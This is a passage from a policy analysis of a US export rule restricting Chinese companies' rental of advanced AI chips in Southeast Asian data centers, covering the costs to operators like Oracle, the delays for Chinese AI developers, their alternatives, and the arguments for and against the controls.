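Oracle's only reported loss so far is the Tencent contract, which it canceled before the rule existed. The contract was worth an estimated $7 billion, about 1 percent of the $664 billion that customers have committed to pay Oracle. Its price came to about $1.60 per chip-hour, less than a quarter of the current index price for a B300. The two prices are not directly comparable, because five-year customers get large discounts and the chips may have been older models. Still, if Oracle can get the same chips and rent them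 to another customer, the cancellation may cost it little.

Losing ByteDance would be more serious for Oracle. If analysts were right in 2025 that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips, Oracle has long leases and many installed servers in Johor that depend on one tenant. If BIS refused a license, Oracle would have to find new customers while other Asian operators were doing the same. It could offer the chips to American AI developers, who can train models in Johor almost as easily as at home. Its loss would then be limited to some months of idle servers and perhaps a lower price.

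### How much Chinese developers depend on rented chips

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by Garcia Herrero, estimates that Chinese companies rent 23 percent of their computing power abroad in 2026 and that the share could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of this foreign demand goes to Southeast Asia, so the region supplies roughly 15 percent of Chinese companies' computing power (0.23 × 0.67).

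The average of 15 percent understates the problem for companies that train the largest models, because they need many of the best chips in one place, which Johor offered. Garcia Herrero expects the main loss to be in training capacity.

Unnamed people who spoke about two developers' plans have given a rough idea of the delay. Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, since BIS reviews licenses case by case and Moonshot could still rent clusters below the threshold.

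Its rival Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by November 26. The rule took effect only a week earlier, so it cannot explain much of the delay. One of the sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. The same source thought the chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

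The effects of the two restrictions are therefore hard to separate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the American government and American competitors. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, chip controls will be only one of the likely causes. A developer that can no longer learn cheaply from American models also needs more computing, so each restriction makes the other worse.

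Chinese developers have several alternatives, none of which fully replaces a large cluster in Johor.

| Alternative | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep renting abroad under a license | The chips are already running | BIS may refuse |
| Rent below the threshold from several operators | No license for the rentals | Poorly suited to one large training run |
| Rent in the United States | Largely outside the November rule | Congress may extend controls to remote access |
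| Buy Chinese chips | No American approval | Slower chips and limited production |
| Buy smuggled servers | The newest NVIDIA chips | Illegal, and very expensive |
| Train smaller or more efficient models | Less computing for each model | American developers can use the same methods |

Chinese chips are the most important of these in the long run. Garcia Herrero compares two, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100. A developer would therefore need 2.2 to 4 of them to match one H100, before any losses from connecting more chips, and the H100 is now two generations behind the best chips. Production is also limited, because AI chip designers compete with phone and car companies for capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The November rule further restricts supply by requiring licenses for some Chinese-designed chips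 made at foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung.

Smuggling remains tempting, but it is expensive compared with renting chips abroad. Stan reports that a B300 server sells for up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. If it holds the usual eight chips, renting the same chips abroad at the November price would cost about $504,000 a year. At that top price, a smuggled server costs nearly seven years' rent, so a company would buy one mainly if it could no longer rent.

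Efficiency is harder to quantify. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times that size. A smaller model needs fewer chips to run and usually fewer to train. Such efficiency weakens a control based on computing power, though a developer with the same methods and more chips would still be ahead.

### The case for the controls and the case against

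John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports the rule. He says America's best chips should not be for sale to its "foremost enemy" and that the rule will help protect the country's lead in AI. BIS puts more weight on military and intelligence uses. A year's delay at Moonshot would help preserve the U.S. lead whatever the model was for, but it would serve BIS's purpose only if Moonshot's models, or others trained on the same chips, would have helped the Chinese military.

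American companies have argued against such controls mainly by pointing to lost sales, as Oracle's Ken Glueck did when he attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. Supporters can reply that NVIDIA can probably sell a chip elsewhere if BIS refuses a license, since buyers now wait half a year or more for a B300, but this holds only while chips are scarce.

Opponents worry more about what Chinese customers will buy instead. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are reportedly moving part of their 2027 NVIDIA budgets to domestic chips, and those orders give Huawei money and experience. Supporters answer that Beijing was promoting Chinese chips anyway, and that officials in Guangdong had pressed Tencent to use them before the rule came out.

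The disagreement depends largely on what holds Chinese chipmakers back. The rule helps them if they lack customers, but if they lack manufacturing capacity, as Garcia Herrero's account of SMIC suggests, new orders mostly add to the backlog and Chinese developers have less computing power for some years. The second case seems more likely in the near term. Over five or ten years, a guaranteed home market could pay for new factories, which would strengthen the objection.

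The sovereignty argument rests on the fact that Washington now decides which large customers a Malaysian data center may serve, even when the service is legal in Malaysia. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, observes that part of the region's appeal was its professed neutrality, as a place where Chinese customers could use American computing. The rule makes that neutrality much harder to maintain. Malaysian and Thai officials have nevertheless asked for compliance or clarity and have not disputed Washington's right to set the terms. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia was a trading nation that welcomed investment and wanted companies to follow the rules.

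The United States answers that a seller may attach conditions to its own technology and that nobody has to buy it. This argument is persuasive for new chips, but less so for an operator that bought its servers lawfully in 2024 and must now either get a license or risk losing future supplies if it wants to keep an existing customer.

China can also retaliate. Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks between Washington and Beijing before their trade truce expires on January 10, because China's control of rare earths and other critical minerals gives it leverage. American lawmakers are also trying to add more export controls to the annual defense bill. Operators with large Chinese tenants need their licenses by February 17, so they will probably have to apply before they know whether the rule will become stricter or looser.
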